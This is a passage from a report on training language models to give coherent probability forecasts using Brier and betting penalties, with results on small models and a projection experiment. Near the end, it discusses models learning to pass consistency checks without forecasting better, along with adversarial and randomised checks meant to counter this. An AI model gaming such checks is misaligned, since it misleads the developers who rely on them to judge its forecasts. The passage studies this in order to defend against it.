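| Facts, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |
| No further training | 0.237 | 0.097 |

With both penalties, the model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, about the same as with facts alone (83.2%). Eight of the ten runs met the study's standard for stability. The Brier penalty alone made negations more coherent, probably because it supplied the right answer to both a statement and its negation, but it did not reduce contradictions across formats. The betting penalty therefore added something that training on known answers had not.

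The method was less stable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs lost its factual accuracy. Four further runs with adjusted settings did not have this problem. Dragonevskiy also replicated the main result on Phi-3.5-mini, which is from a different model family. All of these are small models answering short factual questions, so it is unknown whether the training would improve forecasts.

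He also tried projection without any training. It raised accuracy on statements and their negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered accuracy on statements in two formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. This is consistent with the theorem, because accuracy counts only which side of 50% an answer falls on. If a model assigns a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in the other, averaging gives 0.4 for both. The total squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but both answers are now wrong instead of one.

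Researchers have proposed several safeguards against models that learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. Andrews recommends using the penalty only alongside other training signals, because a coherent model's probabilities could still be terrible. He also suggests wording each problem in several ways and having a second model look for problems that expose contradictions. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks, or selecting them at random for each question. Dragonevskiy tried a simple adversary, a small network that had to find profitable bets among an equal number of worthless ones. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the profitable bets, and training against it reduced contradictions about as well as the exact calculation did.

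An adversary makes it harder for a model to pass the tests by exploiting their gaps, but it can't detect a false belief that the model holds consistently. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, against whom no logical bet guarantees a profit. Correcting such a belief requires known answers, so the safest version of this training loses some of the appeal of working without outcomes.

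Training a model to be accurate may also make its forecasts somewhat more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced its arbitrage violations, although the training didn't target coherence. Developers may be able to use this approach for forecasts that resolve soon. For forecasts that resolve in decades, they would have to train on other questions whose answers are known, and none of these experiments tested whether the benefit carries over.
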